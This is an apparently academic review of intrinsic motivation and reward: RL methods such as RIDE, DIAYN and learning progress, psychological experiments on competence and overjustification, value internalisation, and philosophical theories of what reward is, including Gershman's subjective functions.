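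The effectance reward comes from a program called RIDE. It is the size of the change between one state and the next, counting only features that the agent has learned to affect, divided by the square root of the number of visits to the new state. If opening a door changes the features by 6 units, the agent gets a reward of 6 the first time, 3 on the fourth visit to that state and 2 on the ninth. This decline fits White's view that effectance requires novelty. More recent texts on self-determination theory do not include novelty in the definition.

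For skill use, Lintunen and colleagues chose the method DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"). The program gives the agent a random skill number, and a second network predicts that number from the agent's situation. The agent earns more reward when the network gives the correct number a higher probability, so it learns to behave differently for each number. Agents with simulated bodies learned to run, hop and flip without any reward specific to those movements.

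Learning progress fits several meanings at once. CURIOUS, a program that controls a simulated robot arm, records its recent successes and failures at each group of goals and mostly practises the groups where its success rate is changing fastest in either direction. If its success rate had risen by 0.2 at pushing cubes, fallen by 0.1 at stacking them and stayed the same at reaching, it would practise pushing two-thirds of the time and stacking one-third, apart from a small share of random choices. Because declines count as well as gains, the program returns to skills it is forgetting. It therefore practises at a suitable level of difficulty, which is one way to read task performance, and this practice also produces growth.

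Lintunen and colleagues take this overlap as some support for treating competence as a single need. However, they could not say how effectance, a growing range of skills, and doing well at a chosen task relate to one another. The 2004 playroom agent, for example, gained new skills but was rewarded for surprise rather than for gaining them.

The list is not settled either. Deterding and colleagues, the same four researchers, list only three meanings in their 2026 paper, leaving out skill use. Comparing definitions with formulas shows which rewards could represent competence, but experiments are needed to show whether any of them does.

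### Doing well or getting better

The choice of meaning affects what the theory predicts. Self-determination theory holds that people seek "optimal challenges", neither too easy nor too difficult. Deci and Ryan's 1985 book suggests that intrinsically motivated people prefer tasks with less than an even chance of success, but the 2017 book says that they should succeed at the vast majority of tasks and face harder ones now and then.

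Deterding and colleagues use a small model to show where the trouble comes from. Let s(t) be how well a person does on attempt t, from 0 to 1. If competence means task performance, satisfaction is C(t) = s(t). If it means capacity growth, satisfaction is the improvement since the last attempt, C(t) = s(t) − s(t − 1). They use a learning curve taken from human data, but a simpler rule is enough to show the pattern. Suppose each attempt removes half of the remaining error:

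| | Very hard task | Moderate task | Very easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on attempt 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Success on attempt 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Success on attempt 3 | 0.775 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Improvement on attempt 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Improvement on attempt 3 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0 |

According to the theory, people behave like someone who enjoys improving, who should start with the very hard task and switch once a less practised one would offer larger gains. Someone who enjoys doing well should instead always choose the very easy task.

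The preference for the hardest task depends on assuming that people learn every task at the same rate. If each attempt at the very hard task removed only a tenth of the error, the first improvement would be 0.09, and the moderate task would be more satisfying. On this account, the best difficulty depends on how fast the person learns, so no single success rate would suit everyone.

In questionnaires, people report feeling more competent as a task gets easier. Yet many players choose video games in which they fail repeatedly, and say they find the learning motivating. Deterding and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arises because the questionnaires mostly ask about performance. Of the three widely used scales they examined, only one has an item about learning new skills. This explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking the same players about both performance and learning.

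One could object that self-determination theory describes how competence feels, not what the brain computes. Deterding and colleagues reply that the theory ties the feeling to real growth in ability. If the feeling often failed to match that growth, it would be hard to see why people evolved to seek it. This is a fair reply, but the feeling could still track growth only roughly, as sweetness tracks calories.

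### When a reward reduces interest

In most of the models described so far, the agent adds its intrinsic and extrinsic rewards together. Psychologists have known since the 1970s about the overjustification effect, which tests this assumption. If someone expects a reward for an activity they already enjoy, they may lose interest in it once the reward stops.

Deci reported an early demonstration in 1971. Twenty-four students worked on a block puzzle in three sessions, and half of them received a dollar for each solution in the second session only. In the middle of each session Deci left them alone for eight minutes, free to do what they liked, and measured how long they kept working on the puzzle:

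| Average seconds on the puzzle | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 | 248 | 314 | 199 |
| Never paid | 214 | 206 | 242 |

In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran the classic experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their later interest in it. They studied 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, with the pens out in the classroom and no certificates on offer, the children who had expected the award spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 18.1% for those who got it as a surprise and 16.7% for those who got nothing.

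Psychologists then argued for years about how large and how general the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and concluded that they often do. They found that rewards for taking part, finishing and doing well lowered the time people later chose to spend on the activity by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively, while praise raised it by 0.33.

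Part of the dispute was about which tasks to count. Cameron and Pierce had averaged over dull tasks as well as interesting ones, and a reward can hardly reduce interest in a task that people already find dull. In a 2001 reanalysis, Cameron and her colleagues still called the general claim a myth, but they found a negative effect for interesting tasks when people expected a tangible reward only loosely tied to how well they did. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the nursery-school result than about how much teachers and employers should worry about it.

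A model that adds the two kinds of reward does not predict this result. Suppose drawing brings a child an intrinsic reward of 1 and the certificate adds another 1. While the certificate is on offer, the learned value of drawing rises from 1 toward 2. Once the offer ends, each new experience of drawing moves the value part of the way back toward 1, but never below it. A child who had received the certificate should therefore draw at least as much as one who never had, but in the experiment the children who had received it drew about half as much.

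A modeller could reply that curiosity fades with practice and that a reward makes people practise more. This might explain Deci's result, since the paid students spent longer on the puzzle in session 2. It doesn't explain the nursery-school result, because the children who got a surprise award had taken part in the same kind of drawing session but kept their interest.

Another possibility is that agents judge a reward against what they have come to expect, so that drawing without a certificate feels like a loss. This would explain why promised and surprise awards have different effects. But people should then be disappointed when praise ends too, whereas praise tends to leave them more interested.

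Self-determination theory explains the pattern by what the reward means to the person. A promised prize makes the child feel that someone else is controlling her drawing, which reduces her autonomy, while praise tells her that she is good at it. An MDP could represent this if the state included the agent's belief about why it is acting and the intrinsic reward depended on that belief. A weighted sum of curiosity and task reward leaves this belief out. The belief concerns autonomy, the need that is hardest to express as a reward, which helps explain the omission.

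### What people choose when they are free to choose

Overjustification is evidence against one way of combining rewards. To answer the separate question of whether people respond to learning progress or empowerment at all, researchers have fitted models to people's choices.

In a 2021 study by Alexandr Ten and colleagues, nearly 400 people played an online game with four learning activities of different difficulty, and could switch between them freely. One activity was random, so nobody could learn it. Only some participants were told to learn as much as they could for a later test. Deterding and colleagues report that the model that best fitted people's choices combined performance, improvement and the reduction of uncertainty. People therefore seem to respond both to doing well and to getting better, which would explain why there is evidence for both definitions of competence.

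Fitting a model to people's choices can't show that they find improvement itself rewarding. A person who expects a test has good reason to monitor their progress even if they don't enjoy improving. The participants without a test therefore provide better evidence for an intrinsic reward.

In 2024, Gaia Molinaro and colleagues asked whether people need to see their performance improve before they think they are making progress. In their experiment, 175 people repeatedly chose their own goals and learned how to reach them. Their choices also reflected "latent" learning progress, which they could infer from what they knew about the task before it showed up in their results. How strongly choices reflected latent progress varied between people, partly with whether they had recognised that the task was built from smaller parts.

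This result suggests how people persist with skills that improve slowly at first, for which the usual learning-progress formula gives no reward. A person who has worked out half of a recipe knows they are closer to making the dish, even though every attempt has failed. To do the same, an agent would need a good enough model of the task to recognise partial knowledge.

Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) studied empowerment with a much larger dataset, from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects, which may be useful in further combinations. Players tried combinations that were likely to work, but they also favoured objects that would let them make many more. This preference disappeared in a version of the game that hid what the objects were, so players must have been using everyday knowledge to guess which objects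 would be useful.

The measure here is the number of further objects that an object can lead to. It is based on the same idea as empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, but is a different quantity. The result is also hard to interpret because the goal of the game is to discover new objects. Useful ingredients help with that, so a player who cared only about the final collection would favour them too. An experiment could separate this motive from a desire for options in themselves by offering people options they know they will never have time to use.

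### Twenty rewards and nine flies

Researchers can record much more of a fruit fly's brain than of a person's, although the fly can't describe its motives. In 2023 Luke Brezovec and colleagues held flies by the head on a small floating ball in the dark and recorded their brain activity as they walked. The flies had nothing to find and received no reward. In one region, the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain weakly predicted whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

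In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) used these recordings to compare 20 intrinsic rewards, including prediction error, learning progress, novelty, four forms of empowerment and several methods for discovering skills. Each reward trained an agent in a simulated fly's body, with eyes, a sense of smell and jointed legs. Ten times a second, the agent chose one of seven actions: walking forward, turning gently or sharply to the left or right, stopping or grooming. Training lasted for 50 million choices in arenas with odours and obstacles. The team then stopped the learning, removed each agent's sight and smell, put it on a simulated ball and recorded nine half-hour runs to compare with the nine flies.

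Nine of the 20 agents never turned, or turned in only one direction, which already rules them out as descriptions of a fly. For the others, the team tried to predict the direction of each turn from signals inside the agent's network 8 to 15 seconds earlier. They also tried to predict it from the agent's earlier movements alone, because an agent that walks in circles is easy to predict without looking inside it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. DIAYN and a curiosity method called Never Give Up came closest to the flies:

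| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

Kutscher and colleagues consider DIAYN the best match because its ratio equals that of the flies. An observer can learn something from a fly's brain that its movements don't reveal, and the same is true of DIAYN's internals but not of Never Give Up's. However, DIAYN can be predicted much more accurately than the flies, and Never Give Up is closer to them on both measures of accuracy. The ranking therefore depends on accepting the ratio as the right test.

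The other comparisons also favour DIAYN. In the fly's brain, the difference in activity between the two sides correlates with turning speed (0.191), and their sum correlates with forward speed (0.429). The team found a pair of signals in the DIAYN agent's network with corresponding correlations of 0.153 and 0.413. The best correlations from the same search in an untrained network were 0.021 and 0.113.

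Individual flies also differ in how strongly they favour left or right turns. DIAYN reproduced more of this variety than any other method the team could score. The team compared nine flies with nine DIAYN runs, each of which used a different skill for the whole half-hour. An untrained network on the same schedule showed far less variety, as did another skill-discovery method, so using a different skill in each run does not by itself explain the result.

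But DIAYN's reward explicitly favours skills that a network can tell apart, and on a ball in the dark, skills can differ in little besides turning. DIAYN should therefore produce a wide spread of turning behaviour, whether or not flies work in the same way.

The comparison also treats one agent with nine skills as equivalent to nine flies with one habit each. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a fly's small brain may favour a single fixed strategy, and that evolution spreads different strategies across the population so that together the flies cover more ground. If that is right, DIAYN's reward is closer to fitness than to motivation, because each fly would only need to inherit a habit, such as a tendency to turn left, without finding it rewarding to differ from the others.

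### After the praise stops

People learn many of their values from those who raise them. For example, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys, and years later she still shares when nobody is watching. Self-determination theorists call this process internalisation. It is hard to explain with reinforcement learning, where behaviour that depends on a reward should stop when the reward stops.

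Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that the learner builds a model of its caregiver's rewards and uses the model to reward itself. They extend the MDP with a caregiver who is sometimes present. The agent's total reward is:

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment and R_s is the social reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. R_i comes from a neural network that learns, while the caregiver is present, to predict R_s from the agent's state and action. When the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction replaces the caregiver's praise.

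In the main experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, and the caregiver's praise for reaching the square added 0.4. After 6,000 attempts the caregiver left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square, because without praise it only lost reward by walking and did best by staying still. An agent with the internal model kept reaching the square as often as one that was still getting praise. These results are averages over ten runs.

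A simpler way to keep the behaviour is to stop learning when the caregiver leaves, since an agent with a fixed policy can't unlearn anything. The internal reward is more useful when circumstances change, because the agent can go on learning from it. To test this, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle in the grid and then moved them to grids with five. Agents that continued to learn from the internal reward did significantly better than agents with a fixed policy, and did not differ significantly from agents that still received real praise. The reward model plausibly transfers more easily than the policy because it only has to identify reaching the square as good, whereas the policy has to specify every turn on the way there.

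In another version, the caregiver praised the agent when a second character reached the square. A boulder blocked that character's path, and the agent had to carry the boulder away. The ordinary agent stopped helping after the caregiver left, while the agent with the internal model kept helping.

Internalisation can also go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward model on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. It had found loops in the grid that its faulty model scored as good, and nothing could correct the mistake without the caregiver. Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's error to about a tenth, so a longer childhood would help in this grid.

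The model also learns to value whatever the caregiver rewards. The caregiver could naturally have praised the agent for moving the boulder. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the agent would then have learned to value moving boulders, without understanding that the purpose was to help someone. Children usually have to work out what an adult's approval is for, which this agent cannot do.

Overjustification is another difference between this agent and a child. The agent receives social reward only as a number. If the caregiver rewarded its drawing with certificates, its internal model would keep producing the same reward after the certificates stopped, and the agent would draw as much as before. The nursery-school children drew less. To match them, an agent would have to internalise praise more readily than incentives such as certificates, which would require some way to distinguish being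 valued from being given an incentive.

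## What reward corresponds to in a person (from 2019)

Unlike the nursery-school children, every agent in the previous section had a reward function that someone wrote for it. Comparing the agents with the children requires knowing what a reward function is supposed to describe in a person, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about this.

De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that it is hard to say what reward is in a person because reward has two roles in an MDP. The agent uses it to correct its values, through the TD error, and also tries to maximise its long-run total. The first role needs a simple signal that a nervous system can produce from birth, while the second needs something a person could want for its own sake. A burst of brain activity after eating sugar fits the first role but would be an odd ultimate goal. Many people have their children's well-being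 as an ultimate goal, but no newborn's brain could detect it. De Font-Reaulx calls this problem the puzzle of reward.

### Innate signals

Nativists identify reward with the signals that stimuli such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm trigger innately. Everything else acquires value by predicting those stimuli. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. The word "innate" excludes learned values, which would otherwise qualify because they also train further values. Butlin counts food, sex and some social interactions as rewards, but says people have to learn to value books, sports and particular friendships.

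Nativism fits the TD rule well because it holds that fixed, identifiable stimuli produce a stable number for the reward. It also explains how learning starts, since something has to be rewarding before anything has been learned.

The usual objection is that nativism treats everything else as a means, so a scientist working on a proof would really be seeking food, sex and safety. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to psychological hedonism, the view that people only ever seek pleasure.

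A nativist can reply that more rewards are innate. Butlin suggests that progress in learning is one of them, so a life high in reward would involve knowledge and skill. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews evidence that very young children in every culture studied seek bonding, joint attention and collaboration, and that they are often curious even when it brings them no other benefit. If this is right, the scientist's curiosity needs no further purpose. The reply works less well for love, because although company may be innately rewarding, a parent loves a particular child and would not accept a substitute who was equally good company.

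Rigoli also argues that learning can turn a neutral thing into an end in itself. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats sick. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue without the sugar water. Rigoli concludes that they valued the cue for itself.

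The result shows that the rats were not working for the sugar, but TD learning predicts the same result without any change to the reward function. The cue's stored value falls only when the cue appears and something disappointing follows, which the rats had not yet experienced. Letting the rats keep pressing for many sessions could distinguish the two explanations, because a stored value should fade, as the light's did, while a new primary reward should not.

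The other objection to nativism concerns wireheading, which means manipulating the reward signal instead of bringing about what it was meant to track. If people aim at the signal itself, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced it. De Font-Reaulx replies that people regard behaviour like this, for example compulsive doomscrolling, as pathological and can resist it on reflection.

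More fundamentally, Butlin doubts whether a person has a single reward function. Psychologists widely accept that several systems in the brain learn values, and each could have its own rewards.

### Goals as set points

In 2019 the psychologists Juechems and Summerfield pointed out in *Where does value come from?* that nature provides no explicit reward signal. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation, and the brain has to work out what it is worth. They call this the reward paradox. They accept that evolution produced mechanisms for hunger and fatigue, but note that a hamburger is also worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous before an exam. A modeller can treat hunger as part of the agent's environment, but they find it hard to treat moods and moral attitudes that way.

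Their solution extends homeostatic reward from the body to the rest of life. A person has a current state and a desired state on many dimensions, such as thirst, financial stability and moral worth. As with Keramati and Gutkin's drive, the reward for a step is how much it reduces the distance between the two states, so reward is a by-product of measuring progress.

The approach also reduces planning. To maximise reward over her life, a student would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. Juechems and Summerfield think she instead decides to become a lawyer, then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, such as going to law school, which means passing exams and so spending fewer evenings out.

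Some of their evidence comes from a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even on busy days. A driver who wanted to earn as much as possible for his hours would work longer on busy days and stop earlier on slow ones.

Juechems also ran an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo. The zoo earned one unit for each animal of the scarcer species, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. An offer of 3 more lions would raise those earnings to 5, while an offer of 4 more elephants would add nothing. People gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to the imbalance in their zoo, and activity in one part of the frontal cortex tracked how far a choice restored the balance. However, the payment rule made balance profitable, so someone who cared only about money would also have restored it. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge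 that converting both animals into money limits the conclusions.

Juechems and Summerfield also accept that some behaviour, such as eating more dessert when full, has nothing to do with distance from a goal. Explaining where goals come from is harder, because if reward is progress toward a goal, people can't choose their goals for the reward. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs give rise to simple goals, which require more complex ones, and that friends and advertising supply others. They admit they do not know how people compute goals.

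De Font-Reaulx argues that this point leads to a regress. Acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, but learning needs a target, so a person would already need a goal to acquire one. In his review, Rigoli suggests imitation as one source, since people adopt goals they see others pursue. Imitation can explain how a goal spreads, but not how the first person acquired it.

### Reward as evidence

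On de Font-Reaulx's view, which he calls evidentialism, innate signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", and the mind tries to maximise that quantity rather than the signals themselves. He compares this with vision, where light on the retina helps the brain estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina. In the same way, a reward signal updates the estimate of something's value but is not what the estimate is about.

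Other kinds of evidence can change the same estimate. A person who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, although her tongue has sent no new signal. In an experiment by Balleine (1992), which Rigoli describes, the estimate did not change until evidence arrived. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and some of them then ate their fill. The full rats pressed the lever as often as the hungry ones while it produced nothing, but soon stopped once it produced food again. They seem to have needed to eat while full to learn that food was worth little to them in that state.

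The formal version adds a hidden parameter, θ, to the MDP. It fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each transition. The agent never sees θ, but after each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ. If b(θ) is the agent's current belief, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b(θ)

The agent estimates a state's value by averaging the values the state would have under each θ, weighted by these beliefs. If the model is correct and the evidence is not systematically misleading, the estimate converges to the true value. De Font-Reaulx, writing online as paul dfr, notes that ordinary TD learning is the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it is.

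An example shows why he thinks a rational agent would not wirehead. Suppose pressing a lever is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. Each press produces a strong reward signal. The agent believes that such a signal has a probability of 0.8 if pressing is worthwhile and 0.4 if it isn't. It then learns that a wire from the lever to its brain produces the signal in either case.

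| What the agent believes about the signal | Belief that pressing is worthwhile, after 1 press | After 5 presses |
|---|---|---|
| It is ordinary evidence | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| The wire always produces it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that knows about the wire learns nothing from the signal and has no reason to want more of it. De Font-Reaulx compares such a signal to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works. An agent that wireheaded would be giving itself misleading evidence about what it is trying to achieve.

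The argument depends heavily on that knowledge. In the top row, an agent that doesn't know about the wire is soon almost certain that pressing is worthwhile. The argument also depends on the learning rule. De Font-Reaulx shows that simple TD learning can estimate basic value too, provided that the signal is right on average for every transition. It fails, for example, if basic value depends on healthy eating while the signal responds to sugar. But TD learning has no step for discounting a signal. With a step size of 0.5 and a signal of 1, the TD estimate also reaches 0.97 after five presses, and telling the agent about the wire doesn't change it. To the extent that people learn as the dopamine results suggest, evidentialism explains how they could resist a false reward when they reflect, but they remain vulnerable the rest of the time, which seems to fit doomscrolling.

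It is also unclear how an agent would recognise a misleading signal. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, holds that addictions are rewarding in the same way as adaptive choices and differ only in their time course. An online essay with a similar theory of reward, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares a drug rush to a television screen whose left half suddenly turns blue. The viewer blames the television because televisions often fail like that. One reader objected that some people take a drug and conclude that they value it. This is also consistent with Bayes' rule, since the conclusion depends on the person's prior beliefs about drugs.

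### What basic value could be

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size. He denies that it requires any objective fact about what is good. In his example, a man named Kurt optimises for holiness, and we can explain everything Kurt does without supposing that anything in the world is holy.

Kurt's case supports the claim that a mind can aim at something unreal, but it makes the convergence result harder to apply. Under that result, estimates approach the true θ. If there is no true θ, it is hard to tell whether Kurt was mistaken about his values or has changed them. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything makes such estimates accurate as a separate question.

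*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes that a person has values to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly accounts for the reward signals her brain receives. If she has a change of heart and one valuation fits the signals from both before and after it, she has learned something about her values. Her values have changed if two valuations are needed, as may happen with age or pregnancy. A reader gave the example of rats that dislike strong salt but seek it when they are short of salt, where a single preference for keeping the body in balance explains both reactions. The essay acknowledges that real reward signals might not fit any consistent valuation, in which case there would be no values to estimate.

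This answer brings evidentialism closer to nativism, because innate signals would then largely determine what basic value is. Under evidentialism, though, a person who loves her children would still be aiming at a state of the world with high basic value, whereas on the simplest nativist view she is aiming at the signal. De Font-Reaulx also points out that an agent unsure of its own evidence has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it may later learn that it was wrong about what it valued.

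### Choosing a goal as a second decision

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) takes up the question that Juechems and Summerfield left open. He models goal selection as a decision process one level above the ordinary MDP. Each action at the upper level selects a goal g, which is a state in the lower MDP. While the agent pursues g, it receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 in all others.

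Something must score the choice of goals, and Gershman calls this score the subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own condition and not on an outside task. He wants a score that:

- leads the agent to master many goals without cycling among a few;
- favours goals within its reach and moves on once it reaches them;
- needs little machinery beyond what ordinary learning already uses;
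- does not let the agent cheat by declaring everything rewarding;
- does not depend on fine choices about how to describe states.

Ordinary value fails the first test, since an agent that maximised it would choose the nearest achievable goal again and again. Gershman's candidate is expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the TD errors that the agent can expect while pursuing the goal:

U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

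In his notation the reward belongs to the current state, so δ₀ = R₀ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀), where V̂ is the agent's estimate of the value V. Written out, the sum begins:

[R₀ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)] + γ[R₁ + γV̂(s₂) − V̂(s₁)] + …

The term γV̂(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same happens at every later step. Only the rewards and the first estimate survive, and the discounted rewards add up to V on average, so:

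U = V − V̂

This requires the estimates to be bounded and stay fixed while the errors accumulate. In words, a goal attracts the agent to the extent that pursuing it will go better than the agent expects.

The cancellation is the same as in potential-based shaping, with V̂ as the potential. An agent with a fixed goal therefore chooses the same actions whether it maximises prediction errors or reward. The subtraction does matter when comparing goals, because each goal has its own V̂.

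### How a mastered goal loses its pull

Suppose an agent can reach goal A in 4 steps, B in 8 and C in 12. With γ = 0.9, the goals' true values from the start are 0.656, 0.430 and 0.282. The agent's estimates of these values all begin at zero. For simplicity, assume that each time it pursues a goal, it takes the shortest route, returns to the start, and moves its estimate for that goal halfway to the true value.

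| Choice | U for A | U for B | U for C | Goal chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.282 | A |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.430 | 0.282 | B |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.215 | 0.282 | A |
| 4 | 0.164 | 0.215 | 0.282 | C |
| 5 | 0.164 | 0.215 | 0.141 | B |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.108 | 0.141 | A |

An agent that maximised value would always choose A. A goal the agent cannot reach has a U of zero, because its value and its estimate are both zero, so the agent ignores impossible goals as well as mastered ones.

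After enough practice every U in the table is close to zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of the goals. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture of value and prediction error:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

With α = 0.2, a fully mastered A scores 0.131, which is below an untried C (0.282) but above a fully mastered C (0.056), so the agent explores first and settles on the best goal later.

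An agent that cheats by setting its own rewards benefits only for a while. If it gave itself a reward of 1 in every state, the value of each state would be 10, and the agent would be pleasantly surprised until its estimate reached 10. It could prolong the surprise by learning slowly, but Gershman argues that this would lower the value it actually obtained.

### Does this explain where goals come from?

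The proposal stops the regress because the rule for choosing goals stays the same even as the goals change, so learning always has a target. With these two levels, surprise determines whether a mathematician takes up a problem, but once she has, only the proof counts as reward. This partly answers the old charge of reductionism, which here would be that she works on the proof only for the pleasant surprise.

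Gershman contrasts his scheme with options, which he says keep the same reward function whichever option the agent chooses. In his scheme the choice of goal changes the reward function, as when a decision to have a baby changes what a person finds rewarding. The two differ less than this suggests, because Sutton and colleagues had already given each option a subgoal with its own reward. The real difference is that an agent chooses among options by the task's reward, but chooses among goals in Gershman's scheme by expected surprise.

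The scheme explains how an agent selects goals from states it already distinguishes, but not how it came to distinguish them. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that such distinctions are part of what a person values. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, which leads to different meals than asking whether to have something spicy. Some of her old values survive in how she divides up her options, even though she no longer endorses them. If Aronowitz is right, a theory that starts from a given set of states omits one source of goals.

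Computing U also poses a practical problem, because the agent has to know how much V exceeds V̂. But V̂ is its best estimate of V, and if it knew the estimate was too low, it should already have raised it. It would need a second source of information, such as a record of how often similar goals have turned out better than expected. A related algorithm by Parker and Sheppard (2025) learns a separate estimate of future TD errors. Gershman acknowledges that his framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

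### The evidence from people and pigeons

Gershman cites earlier experiments, none of which were designed to test his theory. Some of them concern hedonic adaptation, the tendency for pleasures to fade. Lottery winners are not in general happier than other people and take less pleasure in everyday events. A food becomes less pleasant as people keep eating it. Both findings fit the idea that a goal becomes less motivating, but other theories explain them too. On Juechems and Summerfield's account, a food loses its appeal because other needs become more pressing. This better explains why the appetite returns the next day, when a learned estimate would still be in place.

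In a 2014 gambling experiment, Rutledge and colleagues found that recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. This is more direct evidence that people enjoy positive surprises, but it doesn't show that they choose goals in order to have such surprises.

Gershman also cites people's preference for rewards that improve over time. Many prefer rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising ones add up to less. He explains this by noting that, before an agent reaches its goal, the TD error roughly equals the rate at which estimated value is increasing. But his own equation, U = V − V̂, does not clearly predict this preference. With γ = 0.9, payments of 1, 2 and 3 have a value of 5.23, while payments of 3, 2 and 1 have a value of 5.61. The rising series therefore has the higher U only if people expect it to be worth over 0.38 less than the falling one. Gershman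 gives no reason why they should, and people who see the whole schedule in advance should not be surprised by either series.

The theory fits information avoidance better. When V̂ is too high, U is negative, and the agent should put off finding out. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing. In a 2011 experiment, people avoided information about their own intelligence or attractiveness after a hint that it might be bad news. The hint gave them a reason to suspect that their estimate was too high.

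Pigeons, by contrast, will give up food for information. In a 1974 experiment, they could choose a white light that was always followed by food, or a light that was equally likely to be green, followed by food, or red, followed by nothing. They preferred the second option, which gave them half as much food, but only when the colours predicted the outcome. Gershman suggests that the delay before the food makes the pigeons underestimate it, so the green light comes as a positive surprise. He notes in support that pigeons make this choice mainly when the delay is long. But if researchers infer optimism from avoidance and pessimism from curiosity, the theory can fit either result. They would need to measure people's expectations first, then check whether people whose expectations are accurate are indifferent to the information.

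Experiments on play show that people pursue odd goals efficiently. Chu and Schulz (2023) put some pencils within easy reach of four- and five-year-olds and others where the children had to jump for them. Most children who were told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while children invited to play a game to get one tended to jump. Gershman's theory would predict this choice, because jumping has a less certain result. But a child could also infer from the invitation that the adult wanted to see something more fun than reaching.

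Gershman's examples of arbitrary goals include a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. His persistence is hard to explain with a theory in which goals become less motivating as they become familiar, since yet another pub can hardly have surprised him much. One could answer that his goal was the record, or that he has a high α. Gershman suggests that α may differ between people, but unless researchers estimate it from separate data, the theory can fit almost any amount of persistence.

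A sharper test would compare Gershman's theory with learning progress, which rewards better predictions whether outcomes are better or worse than expected. Suppose people play a new game and quickly learn to predict their scores, which turn out lower than they expected. If learning progress is the reward, they should return to the game while their predictions are still improving, but if expected prediction error is the reward, they should avoid it. It would be evidence against Gershman's theory if people kept choosing such games without any other incentive.

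## Reward models trained inside the agent, and language models that score themselves (from 2023)

In de Font-Reaulx's theory, a reward signal is only evidence about value, so it can mislead. Artificial agents have a similar problem when the critic in their internal environment is a neural network that is still learning. The critic's early judgements are poor, but the agent has no other reward to learn from.

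### A critic that learns alongside the agent

*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the 2004 diagram and splits its critic into two parts. A discriminator uses the agent's recent observations and actions, τ, to estimate the probability q(y | τ) that a label y is correct. A reward function turns this probability into a reward.

In one task, the agent sees a cluttered image through a small window and has to find a handwritten digit. The agent moves the window, and the discriminator predicts the digit from what the window has shown. The agent earns more reward when the discriminator gives the correct digit a higher probability. DIAYN has the same structure, but its discriminator predicts the agent's skill number instead of a digit.

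The agent and the discriminator each learn poorly when the other performs poorly. An untrained discriminator can't identify the digit even from a perfect view, so the agent gets little reward for looking in the right place. An agent that moves the window at random mostly shows the discriminator clutter, from which it learns little. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues gave a new agent a discriminator already trained in an earlier run. The new agent learned faster and reached higher accuracy than one whose discriminator started from scratch.

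The usual reward in such systems is:

r = log q(y | τ) − log p(y)

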